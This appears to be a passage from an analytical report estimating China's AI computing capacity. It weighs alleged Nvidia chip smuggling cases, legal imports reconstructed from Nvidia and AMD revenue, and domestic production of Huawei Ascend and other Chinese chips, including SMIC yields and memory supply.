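Whether Megaspeed smuggled any chips depends largely on how many of its imports can be accounted for. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of the imported chips, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one".

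Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company says that US and Malaysian officials and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia also says that investigators "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the allegations last year.

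The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials made an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025. Singapore is separately investigating the company for corporate fraud and misleading suppliers. These investigations don't establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

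Nvidia may also have trouble accounting for chips it did not sell to Megaspeed directly. US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports of Nvidia chips. Those imports show that Megaspeed could still get hardware, but not that any of it went to China.

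If all 50,000 chips missing from the first audit went to China, the simplified calculation gives a total of about 790,000 H100e, compared with 434,000 if none did.

That calculation keeps the detection rate at 25 percent, but the Malaysian trade gap suggests the rate should be lower. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, and its missing chips were worth about $1.7 billion. If the chips went to China, they could account for just over half of the $3.2 billion gap, and adding the two figures together would count many of the same chips twice. If they never left Southeast Asia, something else explains the whole gap. Unless that is legitimate trade, it is smuggling that investigators have mostly missed, so the detection rate must be below 25 percent and clearing Megaspeed would reduce the estimate by less than the simple calculation suggests.

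### The allegation of 240,000 chips

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that a Megaspeed executive had allegedly helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. Its two sources said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies.

The audit puts a rough limit on how many of these chips could have come from Megaspeed's own purchases. Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found 86,000 of them outside China even in its first, less successful count. Unless the auditors were fooled or chips moved afterwards, at most 50,000 of the 240,000 could have come from those imports. The other 190,000 or more must have come from other buyers, possibly including some on Epoch AI's list.

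The allegation is hard to reconcile with the trade records. The alleged $7.5 billion is more than twice the Malaysian gap, and it exceeds the $5.7 billion total of that gap and the entire Supermicro case. The allegation could still be true, because the dealings reportedly lasted about three years and some of the chips could have travelled by other routes or sold at higher prices. But one person's deals would then equal about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for a number that large, and people who know about a deal may not know where every chip ended up. The allegation is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously, but it is a poor basis for a new central estimate.

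### Smaller cases

The legal position varies widely from case to case, and so does what each amount measures.

| Case | Amount at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing from first audit | Criminal investigation; company denies smuggling |
| The Information's account | About 240,000 chips | Press report with two unnamed sources |
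| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Greg Lui arrested and charged |
| Aperia | About $250 million of servers | Chief executive pleaded not guilty in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

Hao Global's figure is among the best supported, because the plea deal supports both the number of chips and their arrival in China. It is well under 1 percent of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list. Counting only quantities established in court would make smuggling look negligible, mainly because prosecutions take years.

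The Earthmade case is newer than Epoch AI's list. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reports that prosecutors accuse Lui of using false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. At $25,000 per H100e, $300 million is about 12,000 H100e, which would add around 4 percent to the list's total. The charges came about two years after the alleged shipments, so other cases involving 2025 shipments may well still emerge.

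Charges don't always involve chips that reached China, or even chips that anyone bought. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes a case in which the defendants allegedly misled suppliers about who would use Dell and Supermicro servers. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore was still asking other governments where they had gone next. Gerut describes three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million through fake buyers in Thailand. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. These attempts added nothing to China's compute, but they are evidence of how much buyers were willing to spend on the chips.

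### What turns up in open records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched public documents for restricted Nvidia chips and found very few. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, those shipments amount to 540 to 740 H100e, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

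These counts are lower bounds, and C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. C4ADS included a chip only if a document named it, so it missed any shipment labeled just "computer components." The purchasing records cover about half a year and only one kind of buyer. They leave out private AI companies, which have the most use for large numbers of chips but don't publish tenders. The shipments were also small, averaging $268,000, not much more than the price of a single server in the failed Thai order. A search that finds servers one at a time is unlikely to find a scheme that moves thousands, so the results can't be scaled up to a national total.

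Other sightings mainly show that particular routes and products exist. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). An Israeli security firm, Lava, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips were, and a network can extend beyond China's borders.

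Some diverted chips may also go on to other countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Nobody has estimated how many chips leave this way. Because the estimates concern mainland China, any such chips should be subtracted from the Chinese total, along with any in the C4ADS shipments that went no further than Hong Kong.

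### Nvidia's "drop in the bucket"

Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, which is about a third of the compute in China but only about 3 percent of the world's stock. A company that sells to the whole world could reasonably call that small, so Nvidia's description and Epoch AI's estimate could both be right.

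Nvidia has not published its own total that could be compared with the estimates. Its main argument is that diversion is impractical. A spokesperson told Gerut that it is "a recipe for failure" because AI systems are large and complex, Nvidia gives diverted ones no service or support, and enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Nvidia also points to the Megaspeed inspections and to its own checks on buyers, which it says have led to prosecutions.

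The lack of support probably does make smuggled systems less reliable and harder to run in very large clusters, but that is weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled. Buyers seem willing to accept the risk. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few people would keep paying that much for servers that soon stopped working. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in a low estimate, since evidence of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales.

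### Up, down or neither

The new evidence leaves the central estimate roughly unchanged. Sun's plea and the Earthmade charges raise it slightly, and Nvidia's later count of Megaspeed's chips lowers it by an amount that nobody outside the company can check. The 240,000-chip allegation would raise it a lot if documents or named witnesses supported it.

The trade data are more useful for testing the bottom of the range. If the Malaysian gap is mostly smuggling and few of the Supermicro servers passed through Malaysia, the gap (about 180,000 H100e) and the servers (29,000 to 141,000) add up to roughly 210,000 to 320,000 H100e. This sum doesn't depend on guesses about detection rates or the number of dealers, and it is close to the 290,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. A total far below 200,000 would be plausible only if most of the Malaysian gap had an innocent explanation.

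The central estimate of 660,000 H100e requires another 340,000 to 450,000 H100e from other routes or from chips that Chinese customs never recorded. That much undetected smuggling is plausible, given how late the known cases came to light, but it makes up about half or more of the estimate.

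## Chips China imported legally

Nvidia and AMD supply nearly all of China's legal AI chip imports and report their revenue every quarter, so researchers can estimate legal imports from that revenue without guessing at hidden dealers or detection rates. ChinaTalk puts the total at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of that interval is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate.

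| Chip | Main period of legal sales | What the maker cut to comply | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | Nothing | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Late 2021 to October 2022 | Nothing | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Speed of links between chips | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Speed of links between chips | 116,000 | 116,000 |
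| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | Arithmetic speed | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Uncertain | Arithmetic speed | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Nearly all of these chips reached China before US controls stopped their sale. The controls did not require anyone to give up chips already delivered.

### What each rule allowed

The October 2022 controls required a licence for chips that had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The A100 needed a licence because it scored about 4,990 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

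Nvidia only had to get below one of the limits. It made the A800 by slowing the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 by slowing the H100's from 900 to 400. The arithmetic speed stayed the same, so an H800 still counts as one H100e. Slower links delay large training runs, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can avoid part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. The H100e figures for A800s and H800s therefore somewhat overstate what these chips can do in a large cluster.

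In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test and tightened the limits on processing performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under one of the new limits (2,400).

The H20 suits inference, but it was expensive for its raw computing power. At about $12,000 a chip, it cost roughly $80,000 per H100e, while the H800 had cost about $30,000 and dealers in smuggled chips were quoting around $50,000. A Chinese company that mainly wanted to train models could therefore get more computing power for its money from smuggled chips, even with the markup, than from legal H20s.

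### From revenue to chip counts

For Nvidia, You and colleagues start from the revenue of its "Compute" business, which is nearly all AI chips and servers. They estimate what part of it came from each product and divide by the average price:

chips sold = compute revenue × product's share ÷ average price

Dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue by the chip's average price gives an estimate of how many it sold. From February 2024 to January 2025, the H20 brought in $13.3 billion, about 13 percent of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue. At an average of $12,200 each, that is 1.09 million chips. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, which at $11,400 each is 400,000 more. The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure, which comes from the same data. Analysts quoted by Reuters separately estimated that Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more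 than $12 billion.

The H20's price is the least certain input. Reported prices in 2024 ranged from about $10,000 to $15,000, so $13.3 billion could have bought from 890,000 to 1.33 million chips. Either extreme would change the legal total by less than 40,000 H100e.

Nvidia's disclosures can be used to check the method. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China. The model by You and colleagues estimates 4.3 million, about 8 percent too high. For Blackwell chips, it estimates 2.5 million against Huang's 3 million, about 15 percent too low. Huang's numbers exclude China, so they don't test the Chinese figures directly, but even with errors of that size, estimates of legal imports would be far more certain than estimates of smuggling.

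Researchers know the total spent on A800s and H800s better than they know how it was split between the two chips. Nvidia has apparently never published separate revenue for either chip, so Epoch AI infers both from Nvidia's sales to China, which were about 19 percent of its data centre revenue at the time. The split has little effect on the legal total. At You et al.'s prices, a billion dollars bought about 34,000 H100e in H800s or 26,000 in A800s. If Chinese companies had spent all the A800 money on H800s, the legal total would be only about 12,000 H100e higher.

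Revenue is also a better guide to who bought a chip than to where it ended up. Epoch AI counts every H20 as being in China, although it notes that Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a customer outside China. At $11,400 each, that is about 44,000 chips, but only 6,600 H100e.

### Why the A100 figure is the weakest

Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so it is hard to tell from its sales of the chip how many went to China. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 percent of A100s before the controls. If so, ChinaTalk's 198,000 chips imply worldwide sales of between 1 million and 2 million. ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval for legal imports to uncertainty in this figure.

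The dates are also a problem. ChinaTalk says the figure covers the two years or so before October 2022 and credits Epoch AI's data, but the sales data that You and colleagues publish start in 2022. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If sales were even through the year and were all A100s until October, Nvidia sold about 630,000 A100s from February to September 2022. China's share of 10 to 20 percent would be 63,000 to 126,000, well below 198,000.

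The most likely explanation is that ChinaTalk's figure includes chips from 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI's median estimate for all official Nvidia compute in China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Subtracting the A800s, H800s and H20s leaves about 22,000 H100e, or 70,000 A100s, which fits the range for 2022. The other 130,000 or so chips in ChinaTalk's figure would then be from 2020 and 2021. ChinaTalk doesn't break its figure down by year, so this is only a reconstruction.

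Even if the true number of A100s were double the estimate, the extra 62,000 H100e would lower the smuggled share of in-country compute only from 25 to 24 percent.

### AMD's chips and the cards nobody counts

The MI308X adds little to the total, but its conversion factor looks wrong. In ChinaTalk's figures, each chip counts as 0.66 H100e, which implies an arithmetic score of about 10,500. AMD designed the chip to meet the October 2023 rule, which required a licence for any score of 4,800 or more. A compliant chip could therefore count as at most about 0.30 H100e. At that rate, the 32,500 chips are equivalent to less than 10,000 H100e, rather than 21,500.

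The number of chips is doubtful too. You and colleagues say it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in volume before the US government blocked it in April 2025. But AMD expected the restriction to cost it $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in annual sales, so it had planned to sell many. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports the market research firm IDC's count of 160,000 AMD chips in China. If they were all about as fast as an H20, they would come to 24,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's total for AMD may be about right even if both of its inputs are wrong.

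IDC's figure for Nvidia is 2.2 million cards. It appears to cover only 2025, because the same count gives Huawei 812,000 chips, and You and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000. Legal H20 sales in 2025 were only about half a million, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips that year is 280,000. Together, these leave around 1.4 million cards unaccounted for.

Most of the 1.4 million cards are probably weaker products, such as workstation cards and cheaper data centre chips, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. You and colleagues track only flagship AI chips, so they leave these out. If all 1.4 million cards were as fast as an H20, they would add about 210,000 H100e to legal imports and lower the smuggled share of in-country compute from 25 to 22 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because many of the cards are slower than that and some do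 graphics work rather than AI. But ChinaTalk's interval doesn't account for this effect, because it covers only uncertainty about the products on its list.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. Chinese buyers seem to have expected the requirement. Nvidia sold about 400,000 H20s that quarter, all within about ten weeks, at nearly twice the monthly rate of the year before. These sales added about 60,000 H100e to China's stock, but the buyers would have bought roughly half of that in those weeks anyway.

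The US government reversed its policy in July 2025 and said it would grant licences, but legal sales did not recover because the Chinese government was now discouraging purchases. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, ostensibly to help Chinese chipmakers.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger concession than the return of the H20, since one H200 does arithmetic about as fast as seven H20s. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory. IFP calculates that it exceeds the US performance threshold almost tenfold.

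From January 2026, exporters could apply case by case for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, subject to security conditions. The H200 is made in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

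### How many H200s have arrived

By early November 2026, "several" large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If there were four such companies, about 40,000 chips had arrived.

Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold China more than 40,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the average 2025 Hopper price of about $25,600 given by You et al., that would be 94,000 chips. If Nvidia raised the price by a quarter to cover the tariff, it would still be 75,000. If Nvidia sold only 40,000, the average price would have been $60,000.

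Both figures can be right if some of the chips Nvidia sold were still in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips at $25,600 each would cost over $15 billion, more than six times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales to China, or the two people may have overestimated. A reasonable estimate for the mainland is therefore 40,000, and perhaps 90,000 at most. Either figure is small compared with the flow of smuggled compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 480,000 H100e for 2025.

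Beijing is the main obstacle. Chinese officials want to reduce dependence on American technology. In July, they reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but preferred that they use Chinese chips for inference. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allow each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

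Using the chips in Hong Kong instead is impractical at this scale. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says the city lacks the power. Epoch AI estimates that each H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment, so 600,000 would need nearly 900 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had also stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia can do without the business, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

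Small numbers of H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and they are hard to classify. A chip that a US-licensed customer brings in without Beijing's approval may break Chinese import rules but not American export controls, in which case it doesn't count as smuggled here. A chip does count as smuggled if a middleman sells it to an unlicensed buyer.

Prices suggest that the legal route has done little to meet demand. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. That is over $100,000 a chip, while H100 servers have typically cost about $35,000 a chip on public price lists. As long as Beijing holds back licensed chips, smugglers can charge a large premium for chips that Washington has approved.

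Chinese companies are also trying to buy weaker chips that need no special arrangement. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a sticker price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). If the card is about as fast as the H20, the full order would add about 450,000 H100e and double China's legal stock. But most of the order won't arrive soon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* describes a report that Chinese orders total twice that value and that Nvidia can supply only about 1 percent of them. At the same price per card, that 1 percent is about 60,000 cards, or 9,000 H100e.

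### Ageing chips

These estimates don't subtract failed or retired chips. They probably overstate legal imports more than any other part of China's compute, because legal imports include the oldest chips. The A100s are now four to six years old, near the end of their typical lifespan. The A800s and H800s will be at least three years old by the end of 2026. Together these chips make up 47 percent of the legal total.

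Failures alone would probably remove only a modest amount of compute. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, the legal stock would have lost about 45,000 H100e, or a tenth, by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips are newer, so they would have lost about 18,000 H100e, or 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate. Subtracting failures from every category would raise the smuggled share slightly, by less than the uncertainty in almost any other input.

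Retirement is harder to predict because it depends on what the owner could install instead. An American cloud company may scrap a working A100 to free its power and floor space for a Blackwell chip that does eight times as much. Chinese companies have fewer replacements available, so they have more reason to keep old chips running. Even in the United States, demand for older chips is strong enough that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave retires none in 2026. Most of China's working A100s are probably still in use, though perhaps for smaller jobs than their owners bought them for.

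## Chips made in China

Chinese chipmakers have supplied about as much compute as legal imports and smuggling combined. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about half of the Chinese-made chips and more than three quarters of their compute.

| Maker and chip | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
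| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
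| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

The interval is wide mainly because the conversion factors are uncertain, especially Huawei's. If ChinaTalk's other figures are unchanged, smuggled chips would make up 31 percent of in-country compute at the low end of the interval and 22 percent at the high end.

### How many Ascends Huawei has made

Estimates made in 2025 of Huawei's output that year differed by a factor of four. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 805,000 from supplies of silicon and memory, including 653,000 910Cs. They put 2024 output at 507,000, mostly 910Bs.

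The later figures from IDC (812,000) and Epoch AI (800,000) support the higher estimate. If the true number were 400,000 and the overcounted chips were all 910Cs, China's domestic compute would be about 310,000 H100e lower and the smuggled share would be 30 percent.

Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, with a combined compute of 880,000 H100e. This is almost twice as many chips as in 2025 but only about 60 percent more compute, because Huawei's new Ascend 950 provides less compute than the 910C. According to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, compared with more than 300,000 a year earlier. In 2025, Huawei's full-year total was at most 2.7 times its first-half total. The same ratio in 2026 would give up to 1.55 million chips, so the forecast looks reasonable.

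### The other makers

IDC's figures for 2025 mostly fit ChinaTalk's. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports that T-Head shipped about 265,000 cards that year and that Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. All three numbers are well within ChinaTalk's running totals. MetaX is an exception, since its 4 percent of the 1.65 million Chinese cards comes to about 66,000. ChinaTalk's count for MetaX, which stops around mid-2025, is only 25,000. Correcting this would add about 10,000 H100e.

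ChinaTalk also leaves out some small firms that publish no specifications. Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* lists two of them, Sunrise and Tsingmicro, among the companies with orders for more than 10,000 chips. If each firm had shipped 20,000 chips that were as fast as T-Head's, they would add about 6,000 H100e.

In the first half of 2026, T-Head had 7 percent of China's AI chip shipments, Cambricon 5 percent, Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Those shares imply about 380,000 chips, or roughly 65,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion factors. Huawei's 572,000 chips add about 340,000 H100e if they averaged 0.6 each, as Epoch AI's forecast implies. Chinese makers therefore added roughly 400,000 H100e in six months, almost half the total ChinaTalk had counted before.

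Forecasts for the full year differ partly because they count different products. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES must be excluding many weaker cards.

Smaller firms cannot simply make more chips when demand rises. China reportedly allocates its advanced manufacturing capacity centrally and gives Huawei first priority, followed by companies such as Cambricon and T-Head, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry*. Even a firm with a good design needs a manufacturer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that Biren's BR100 briefly gave China the lead on paper in 2022, but export restrictions cut Biren off from its manufacturer in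 Taiwan and it never made the chip in large numbers.

### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend chip consists mainly of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and memory. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the logic dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies and memory into a single chip.

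SMIC prints many dies on each silicon wafer and discards those with fatal defects. The share that works is the yield. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's reported yield for this class of chip below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and riskier.

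Large dies suffer most, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a 910C die of about 665 square millimetres would have a yield of 18 percent, and an Ascend 950 die of about 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from each one. Both chips use two dies, and a 950 does about two thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, so a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs.

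This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has weaker specifications than the one before it. McGuire sees the decline as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful AI chips in large quantities.

Even with poor yields, SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At a yield of 35 percent, and with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, making them would take about 45,000 to 50,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so Huawei would need only about a month's production. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on those lines, but Patel and colleagues still conclude that memory is the bottleneck.

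### How memory limits the number of chips

Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by memory source. In the H100e column below, each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 and each 910C as 0.76. The column adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own total of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
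| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 910C figure depends on how much of its foreign HBM stockpile Huawei had left. Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks, or ten for each working chip if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. A 910B uses half as many. Huawei's production from late 2024 to the end of 2025, about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, would have consumed 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in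 2025.

Chinese-made HBM is harder to forecast because production is growing so fast. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It assumes that most of the increase comes late in 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded earlier in the year, the forecast of 240,000 could be much too low.

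Half of the forecast, the 750,000 950PRs, doesn't depend on HBM. That figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The 950PR's memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C's. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Decoding, in which the model writes its answer, depends more on memory speed, so Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT.

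In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 suggest that they underestimated how many chips it could sell with slower memory, though they may still be right that those chips are unsuitable for these uses.

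Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's growth will depend much more on CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, only slightly more than its 2026 output from all sources. The figure would be higher if Huawei kept using slower memory. Releasing better designs sooner doesn't increase the supply of memory. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admits that it can't meet demand.

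### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Much of the compute counted as Chinese comes from foreign silicon. The research firm TechInsights took apart several Huawei 910Cs and found dies made by TSMC and parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that TechInsights had analysed the same die in October 2024 and that TSMC had since stopped making it, Notebookcheck reports.

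Huawei got the dies through intermediaries. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching a design ordered by the Chinese company Sophgo, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The South China Morning Post, which carried the story, says TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a lower figure of more than 2 million, which US officials gave to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The center says the shipments violated US export controls. TSMC says it complied with the law.

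Both estimates of TSMC's deliveries are large compared with Huawei's output. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so ChinaTalk's figure of 1.25 million Ascends made through 2025 implies 1.9 million dies. With a fifth lost in packaging, Huawei needed about 2.4 million dies. The higher estimate of TSMC's deliveries, 2.9 million, would have been enough for all of these Ascends, and the lower estimate, 2 million, would have been enough for 84 percent of them.

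The number of TSMC dies Huawei used is less certain. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues include SMIC dies in their production figures, but say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. TechInsights' samples may not be typical. Still, TSMC probably supplied more than half of the dies, because Huawei had little reason to leave finished TSMC dies in storage while SMIC was discarding so many of its own.

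The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of the 13 million stacks to China between those dates. The new controls did not yet prohibit those sales, but Samsung's customers passed the stacks to Huawei, which was already on a US trade list restricting its access to goods made with American technology. Those transfers may therefore have been unlawful.

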